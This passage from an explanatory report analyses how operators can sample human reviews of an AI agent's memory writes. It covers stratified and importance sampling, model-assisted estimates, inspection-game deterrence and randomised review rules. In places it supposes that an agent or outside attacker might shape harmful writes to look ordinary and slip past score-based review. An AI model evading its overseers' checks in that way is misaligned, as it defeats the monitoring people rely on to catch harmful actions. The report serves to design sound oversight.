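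The second row shows that the biased method was closer for a single year's estimate. With bias and variation combined, the model-based estimate was typically off by about 19%, compared with about 25% for the steadier bandit setting. But an operator using the model-based estimate would not know the size or direction of its bias, and averaging more years would not remove it. Henderson and colleagues regard such estimates as unacceptable for many public purposes, and federal guidelines from 2018 asked agencies for statistically valid estimates.

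Tax errors are also much more common than harmful writes. Almost half of the random audits led to a correction of at least $200, so 600 audits gave the algorithm hundreds of informative cases. The results probably apply better to ordinary errors, which make up 20% of writes, than to harmful writes, which make up 0.2%. They also come from replaying old audits, in which taxpayers could not react to the selection method.

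### Drawing by score within groups

*Importance sampling* uses the risk score to set each write's chance of selection, without sharply dividing writes into flagged and unflagged. If the score is good, reviewers see many more bad writes than in a uniform sample, and weighting corrects the estimate for the unequal chances of selection.

If the score is bad, some harmful writes get very large weights. Suppose a harmful write looks so ordinary that its chance of selection falls to 0.1%. If reviewers draw it, it counts as 1,000 harmful writes. That week's estimate is then useless, although the estimate is still unbiased over many weeks.

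Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, both at Amazon, try to keep the benefit and limit the damage by combining importance sampling with strata. Each group receives reviews in proportion to its size, and the score influences only the choice within the group. Their estimate of the error rate is

$$\hat\epsilon = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{k=1}^{n_h} z_{hk}\,\frac{p_{hk}}{q_{hk}},$$

where $z_{hk}$ is 1 if the $k$-th case drawn from group $h$ is an error and 0 otherwise, $p_{hk}$ is its chance of selection in a uniform draw from that group, and $q_{hk}$ is the chance that the score gave it. However high its scores, one group can't take reviews away from another.

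They tested the method on six classifiers whose errors they already knew. They measured *relative efficiency*, the mean squared error of a random sample divided by that of the new method with the same number of labels. An efficiency of 6 means random sampling would need about six times as many labels to be as accurate.

| Task and number of labels | Error rate | Strata only | Importance sampling only | Combined |
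|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial classifier, 500 | 0.44% | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 100 | 0.99% | 0.95 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Breast cancer, 50 | 2.46% | 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default, 500 | 18.88% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

On the industrial classifier, 500 labels were equivalent to about 3,160 random ones. Its error rate of 0.44% is fairly close to the invented rate of harmful writes, so the result is encouraging. The reduction in labels was much smaller for credit default, where errors were common and neither the strata nor the score helped much.

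The method doesn't require the scores to be *calibrated*, meaning that 10% of the cases rated at 10% really are errors. Poor calibration affects the precision of the estimate but doesn't bias it. In the breast-cancer test, importance sampling alone was no better than random sampling, but adding strata fixed this. However, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that the combined method beats stratified sampling only if the score reduces the variance on average across the groups, and a score that gives low values to many real errors can fail that condition. With 2,500 labels on the industrial data, the combined method was also no better than importance sampling alone (4.5 against 4.9).

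The reported results come from configurations selected from a larger set of experiments, so an operator who has to choose the groups, and how strongly to follow the score, before seeing any labels may save less. In these tests the scores came from the classifiers' own output, which may predict a classifier's mistakes better than a suspicious phrase predicts a harmful memory.

Greater efficiency also does not remove the minimum of 514 reviews needed to certify 50% recall. That minimum applies to every method whose guarantee holds however the missed writes are arranged, including when they all have low scores. Importance sampling can improve the estimate when the score is informative, but it cannot prove that the score has no blind spot.

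### Adding a model's verdicts

A language model could judge all 10,000 writes for much less than people would charge, but its verdicts contain errors of their own. *Prediction-powered inference* uses people's verdicts on a random sample to measure and subtract those errors. If $f_j$ is the model's verdict on write $j$ and $y_j$ is the reviewer's, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\ \text{reviewed}}(y_j-f_j).$$

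Suppose a model rejects 90% of the ordinary errors in the invented week and wrongly rejects 10% of the other writes. It rejects 2,600 writes in total, or 26%. In a typical random sample of 300, it rejects 78 writes while reviewers find 60 errors, so its rejection rate is six percentage points higher than the error rate. Subtracting six points from 26% gives the correct rate of 20%. The margin of error is 3.5 percentage points, compared with 4.5 from the 300 reviews alone. Without the model, reviewers would need to check about 500 randomly sampled writes to get the same margin.

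The correction is valid even if the model is poor, as long as reviewers' verdicts are right, the sample is drawn at random from the same writes, and the operator did not train the model on the verdicts used to correct it. Precision improves only if the model's mistakes also vary less than the errors themselves.

For rare harmful writes, this second condition can easily fail. If the operator used the invented risk score as the model and treated all 300 flagged writes as harmful, they would have to correct for 284 false alarms to count only 20 harmful writes. The standard error would be nearly 100 harmful writes, about four times what it would be if they ignored the score. Replacing each yes-or-no verdict with a calibrated probability, such as 5.3% for a flagged write, avoids this loss of precision, but the estimate is then only slightly better than one from a plain random sample.

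*Active inference* adds a choice of which writes people check. It gives a higher chance of review to writes on which the model is likely to be wrong, and divides each correction by that chance:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j + \sum_{j\ \text{reviewed}}\frac{y_j-f_j}{\pi_j}\right].$$

The software must fix $\pi_j$ before anyone sees the verdict on write $j$, and $\pi_j$ must be above zero for every write, even those the model seems certain about. Otherwise, a model that confidently approved all four missed writes would never receive a correction for them.

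## What changes when the source of harmful writes responds to the selection rule?

Active inference and the other ways of dividing the budget treat the harmful writes as fixed. The invented week has 20 of them, no matter which writes the operator chooses to review. This is reasonable for ordinary errors, because a faulty calendar tool makes the same mistakes whether or not anyone checks its writes. But someone who wants an agent to store a false bank account may write something different after learning which writes people review.

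The evidence differs by source. Donated ChatGPT records show accidental errors in real memory stores. Gao and colleagues tested content planted by outsiders, but they used a fixed set of attacks, so their results do not show how attackers would react to a review rule. An agent could also word its own notes with the review rule in mind. None of the memory studies discussed above tested for this, so the calculations below treat it as hypothetical.

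People do react to inspection in other settings. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models ticket checks on Munich's public transport and predicts that fines would just cover the cost of the inspectors. In practice, fines covered only about half of it. Avenhaus suggests this is partly because habitual fare-dodgers often recognise the inspectors before anyone can check their tickets.

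### What a secret random draw preserves

Suppose the risk score flags every harmful write that comes from a web page and none that comes from the calendar tool. If 16 harmful writes come from web pages and four from the calendar tool, the score's recall is 80%. If the source of the harmful writes later produces ten of each, recall falls to 50%, although the score has not changed. A larger set of past cases would not have helped predict this drop, because those cases contain the old mix.

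A uniform draw does not depend on a write's content, so rewording a write cannot change its 3% chance of review. This holds only if the source cannot predict the draw. The operator should therefore pick the random numbers after the agent has made the writes, and keep the original text so that nobody can alter a write between selection and review. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) makes a related argument about airport security, finding that a system that chose passengers by profile was less secure than random searches.

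The 3% is only the chance that a person opens the write. If reviewers recognise 80% of harmful writes, the chance of catching any given one is 2.4%. If the source switches to writes that reviewers recognise only 20% of the time, as might happen with dormant or combined records, that chance drops to 0.6%. A clean sample of 300 would then put the upper bound on harmful writes at 5% instead of 1%. Seeded test items modelled on the old writes would not reveal the change.

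### How large the penalty must be

Review can also prevent harmful writes by making their source expect to lose more than it gains from attempting them. An *inspection game* is a mathematical model of a conflict between someone who may break a rule and an inspector who can check only some of what they do.

Suppose a source gains $g$ if a harmful write escapes, loses $L$ if reviewers catch it, and gets nothing if it does not try. If reviewers catch the write with probability $q$, the expected payoff from trying is

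$$(1-q)g-qL.$$

This is zero or less when

$$q \ge \frac{g}{g+L}.$$

Avenhaus derives the same threshold for a state that is considering whether to break an arms-control treaty. At a review rate of 3%, with perfect reviewers, the loss $L$ must be at least $0.97/0.03 \approx 32$ times the gain $g$. If the loss only equalled the gain, reviewers would have to catch at least half of all harmful writes.

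*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) also accounts for the chance that an inspector misses a violator during an inspection. For memory writes, this means multiplying the review rate by reviewer sensitivity. The table applies the threshold to harmful writes whose risk scores are too low for targeted review.

| Weekly reviews (invented example) | Chance of review for a low-scoring write | Loss needed, perfect reviewers | Loss needed, 80% sensitivity |
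|---|---|---|---|
| 300 random | 3% | 32 times the gain | 41 times |
| 200 highest-scoring, 100 random | 1.02% | 97 times | 122 times |
| 270 highest-scoring, 30 random | 0.31% | 323 times | 404 times |
| 300 highest-scoring | 0% | No loss is enough | No loss is enough |

Targeted reviews still discourage the writes they cover. If a perfect reviewer checks every high-scoring write, the source gains nothing by producing a harmful one. But a flagged queue with few harmful writes is then hard to interpret. The source may have given up or switched to harmful writes that score low, and only the randomly sampled reviews can help the operator tell which.

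Actual penalties are often much smaller than 32 times the gain. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) cites Chinese fines for unlicensed exports of five to ten times the illicit turnover. If turnover is a fair measure of the gain, such fines deter only when the authorities check 10% to 20% of exports. In the paper's other example, Virginia charges drivers who evade a toll the unpaid amount plus a fee of up to $100. For a hypothetical $3 toll, the maximum fee is 33 times the gain, so checking 3% of drivers would be just enough to deter evasion.

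### Matching review rates to the possible gain

The more a source gains from a harmful write, the higher the review rate must be. Das and colleagues study an authority that pays people according to what they report about themselves and audits some of the reports. They find audit rules that come arbitrarily close to the best possible result. These rules audit higher-paying claims more often, so that no kind of false claim is much more attractive than another.

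Suppose the loss is 100 units, a harmful write about payments gains the source 10, and any other harmful write gains it 1. With perfect reviewers, the thresholds are 9.1% ($10/110$) for payments and 1% ($1/101$) for the rest. If 1,000 of the week's 10,000 writes concern payments, reviewers need to check about 91 of these and 89 of the others, 180 in all. Applying the higher rate to all writes would take 909 reviews.

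Like weighting writes by the permissions they affect, this rule does not depend on suspicion. A source can make a payment instruction look ordinary, but it cannot avoid the higher review rate without giving up the payment. The rule works only if the operator classifies writes correctly, and the gains and losses are guesses. Avenhaus notes that where violators gain more and inspectors therefore check more, violations are also more concentrated. So reviewers might keep finding more harmful writes about payments even with a good rule.

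### Does the source have anything to lose?

An outsider who hides text in a web page may lose very little if a reviewer rejects the resulting write. The operator can block the page, but may never learn who wrote it. If the loss from a rejected write is a tenth of the gain from an accepted one, reviewers would have to catch 91% of such writes to deter the outsider. If there is no loss, the outsider still has a positive expected gain even when reviewers catch 99% of them.

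The effort an attempt takes can also deter people. Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, include this effort in a model of employees who look at confidential records without permission. With no penalty and a 3% chance of failure, the effort would have to equal at least 97% of the gain to make the attempt unattractive. Hospital employees, one of the groups they study, also have jobs to lose and can be identified from access logs. Some sources of memory writes, such as an operator's own staff or a contracted supplier, are in a similar position.

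What an agent could lose is much less clear. An operator can delete its notes, restrict its tools or retrain the model, but these actions deter an agent only if it chooses what to write partly to avoid them. An agent that makes a harmful write through a misunderstanding is not weighing a gain against a loss, so the threat of review does not deter it. For a hypothetical agent that did weigh them, nobody would know what values of $g$ and $L$ to put in the formula. The operator can still correct the harmful writes that reviewers find, but should not count on the threat of review to prevent others.

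Raising the penalty also has drawbacks. *Audit Games* (2013) counts a loss to the defender from punishing, such as the creation of a fearful environment. An operator who blocks a website also blocks the correct information on it. At the invented specificity of 99%, a severe automatic penalty after a random sample would fall on innocent sources about six times as often as on guilty ones, unless someone checked the rejected writes again. Avenhaus shows that false alarms also weaken deterrence, because obeying the rules no longer guarantees avoiding the penalty.

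### Announcing the rate and hiding the draw

A review rate deters only sources that know about it, so the operator has a reason to announce the rate but keep secret which writes are drawn for review. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) use the term "inspector leadership" for games in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that a source that can see each inspection obeys the rules while any inspections remain and breaks them once the inspector has run out. Suppose an inspector has one inspection for four weeks, the source wants to commit one violation, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from succeeding. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should inspect in the first week with probability 1/5. If the inspection is still unused, the probability rises to 1/4 in the second week,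 1/3 in the third and 1 in the fourth. The inspection has a 60% chance of taking place before the last week, after which the source can violate safely, so the source's average payoff is 0.6 of the gain.

If the source could not see the inspection, the inspector could choose one of the four weeks at random. A violation would then succeed three times in four, for an average payoff of $0.75-0.25=0.5$. Secrecy helps, but a 25% chance of inspection is too low to deter violations when the penalty only equals the gain.

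The same problem can arise within a single week. If reviewers used up their 300 reviews by Thursday, Friday's writes would have no chance of review. The operator could instead draw about 43 writes at the end of each day. It could also select each write independently with a probability of 3%, which would usually give a weekly total between about 265 and 335.

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a similar approach since 2007, with a program called ARMOR that randomised their vehicle checkpoints and later their dog patrols. In Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random*, an airport police official explains that terrorists may watch a target for 18 to 36 months to find patterns in its security. The program also took account of differences between terminals, so the patrols were not uniform. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), the rarity of security incidents made ARMOR especially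 hard to evaluate, but police seized significantly more firearms and drugs after its introduction and continued to use it for ten years. The seizures suggest the checks were finding more, but they do not measure how many attacks the patrols deterred.

Yan and colleagues apply the idea to a review queue. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff opened electronic patient records about 1.8 million times on a workday, which triggered more than 30,000 alerts. Privacy officials could investigate only a small fraction of them. Yan and colleagues argue that ranking alert types by potential impact is inadequate, because a would-be violator can weigh the benefit of each violation against the chance that it will be investigated. Their method randomises the order in which officials investigate alert types and limits the effort spent on each type. In their tests, it significantly outperformed methods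 that ignored strategic behaviour.

For example, suppose 300 writes about payments and 300 about new contacts arrive in the review queue each week, and reviewers have time to check 300. If they always start with payments, they will never reach the contacts. If they instead choose the order at random each week, putting payments first two-thirds of the time, each payment write has a 67% chance of review and each contact write a 33% chance.

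These models usually assume that the attacker learns the random rule before acting. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) acknowledges legitimate doubts about whether this is always true. The operator's reviews will not deter an outsider who has never heard of them, although a uniform draw still has a 3% chance of selecting each harmful write.

### Press's square-root rule

A random draw can also favour suspicious writes without excluding the others. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) works out how strongly it should favour them. The paper is about using ethnicity or nationality to select people for extra security screening, but the mathematics applies to any list.

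Suppose exactly one of $N$ writes is harmful, and write $i$ is the harmful one with a known probability $p_i$. Reviewers repeatedly draw a write, choosing write $i$ with probability $q_i$ each time. They keep no record of earlier draws, so the same write can come up again. If write $i$ is the harmful one, they need $1/q_i$ draws on average to find it. The overall average is therefore

$$T=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

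With uniform selection, $q_i=1/N$ and $T=N$. With selection in proportion to suspicion, $q_i=p_i$, so every term in the sum equals 1 and $T$ is again $N$. The two rules take equally long on average because proportional selection finds suspicious-looking harmful writes faster but ordinary-looking ones more slowly, and the two effects cancel.

To find the best rule, minimise $T$ subject to $\sum q_i=1$. Using a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for this constraint and setting the derivative with respect to $q_i$ to zero gives

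$$-\frac{p_i}{q_i^2}+\lambda=0,$$

so $q_i$ must be proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$. Scaling the probabilities to add up to 1 gives

$$q_i=\frac{\sqrt{p_i}}{\sum_j\sqrt{p_j}}, \qquad T_{\min}=\Big(\sum_i\sqrt{p_i}\Big)^2.$$

In the invented week, suppose reviewers are looking for one harmful write, with an 80% chance that it is among the 300 flagged writes and a 20% chance that it is among the other 9,700. Each flagged write is then about 129 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one, but reviewers using the square-root rule draw it only about 11 times as often. About 26% of draws go to flagged writes, which is close to their share under Neyman allocation because that method has the same square-root form for rare errors.

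| Selection rule (invented example) | Average reviews to find the harmful write | Chance of finding it in 300 reviews | Same chance if it is unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with repeats | 10,000 | 3% | 3% |
| Proportional to suspicion, with repeats | 10,000 | 44% | 0.6% |
| Square root, with repeats | About 3,500 | 19% | 2.3% |
| Highest suspicion first, each write once | About 1,150 | 80% | 0% |

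If reviewers can continue until they find the harmful write, the square-root rule is the best of the three rules that allow repeat reviews. Ranking is better because it never reviews the same write twice. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (Hoogstrate and Klaassen, 2013) proves that ranking is optimal when reviewers can put the whole list in order and recognise the target with certainty. An operator with a log of writes can meet the first condition.

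The comparison changes again when the number of checks is limited. Hoogstrate and Klaassen report Meng's objection that it then makes little sense to minimise the average number of checks needed, because the target may escape altogether, and the aim should be to make that less likely. With a limit of 300 draws, proportional selection is more than twice as likely as the square-root rule to find the harmful write, even though it takes almost three times as long on average when there is no limit.

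Repeated draws make more sense if reviewers can miss the harmful write. If they recognise write $i$ with probability $s_i$ on each look, the best memoryless rule makes $q_i$ proportional to $\sqrt{p_i/s_i}$. A write that is a quarter as easy to recognise should therefore come up twice as often. Reviewers who keep a record can do better by always choosing the write with the largest value of

$$p_i(1-s_i)^{m_i}s_i,$$

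where $m_i$ is the number of times they have already approved it. At 80% sensitivity, they would check all 300 flagged writes four times before opening an unflagged one. That conclusion depends on accurate values of $p_i$ and on reviewers' mistakes being independent, which is unlikely.

All these rules also assume that the $p_i$ stay the same after the source learns how reviewers select writes. If the source can instead make every harmful write look ordinary, the last column of the table applies, and the ranking that was best against a fixed source finds none of them. The square-root rule does nearly as well as uniform selection in that column, but no rule can give the write least likely to be reviewed a higher chance of review than uniform selection does. With 300 reviews for 10,000 writes, the average chance is at most 3%, so the lowest chance cannot exceed 3%.
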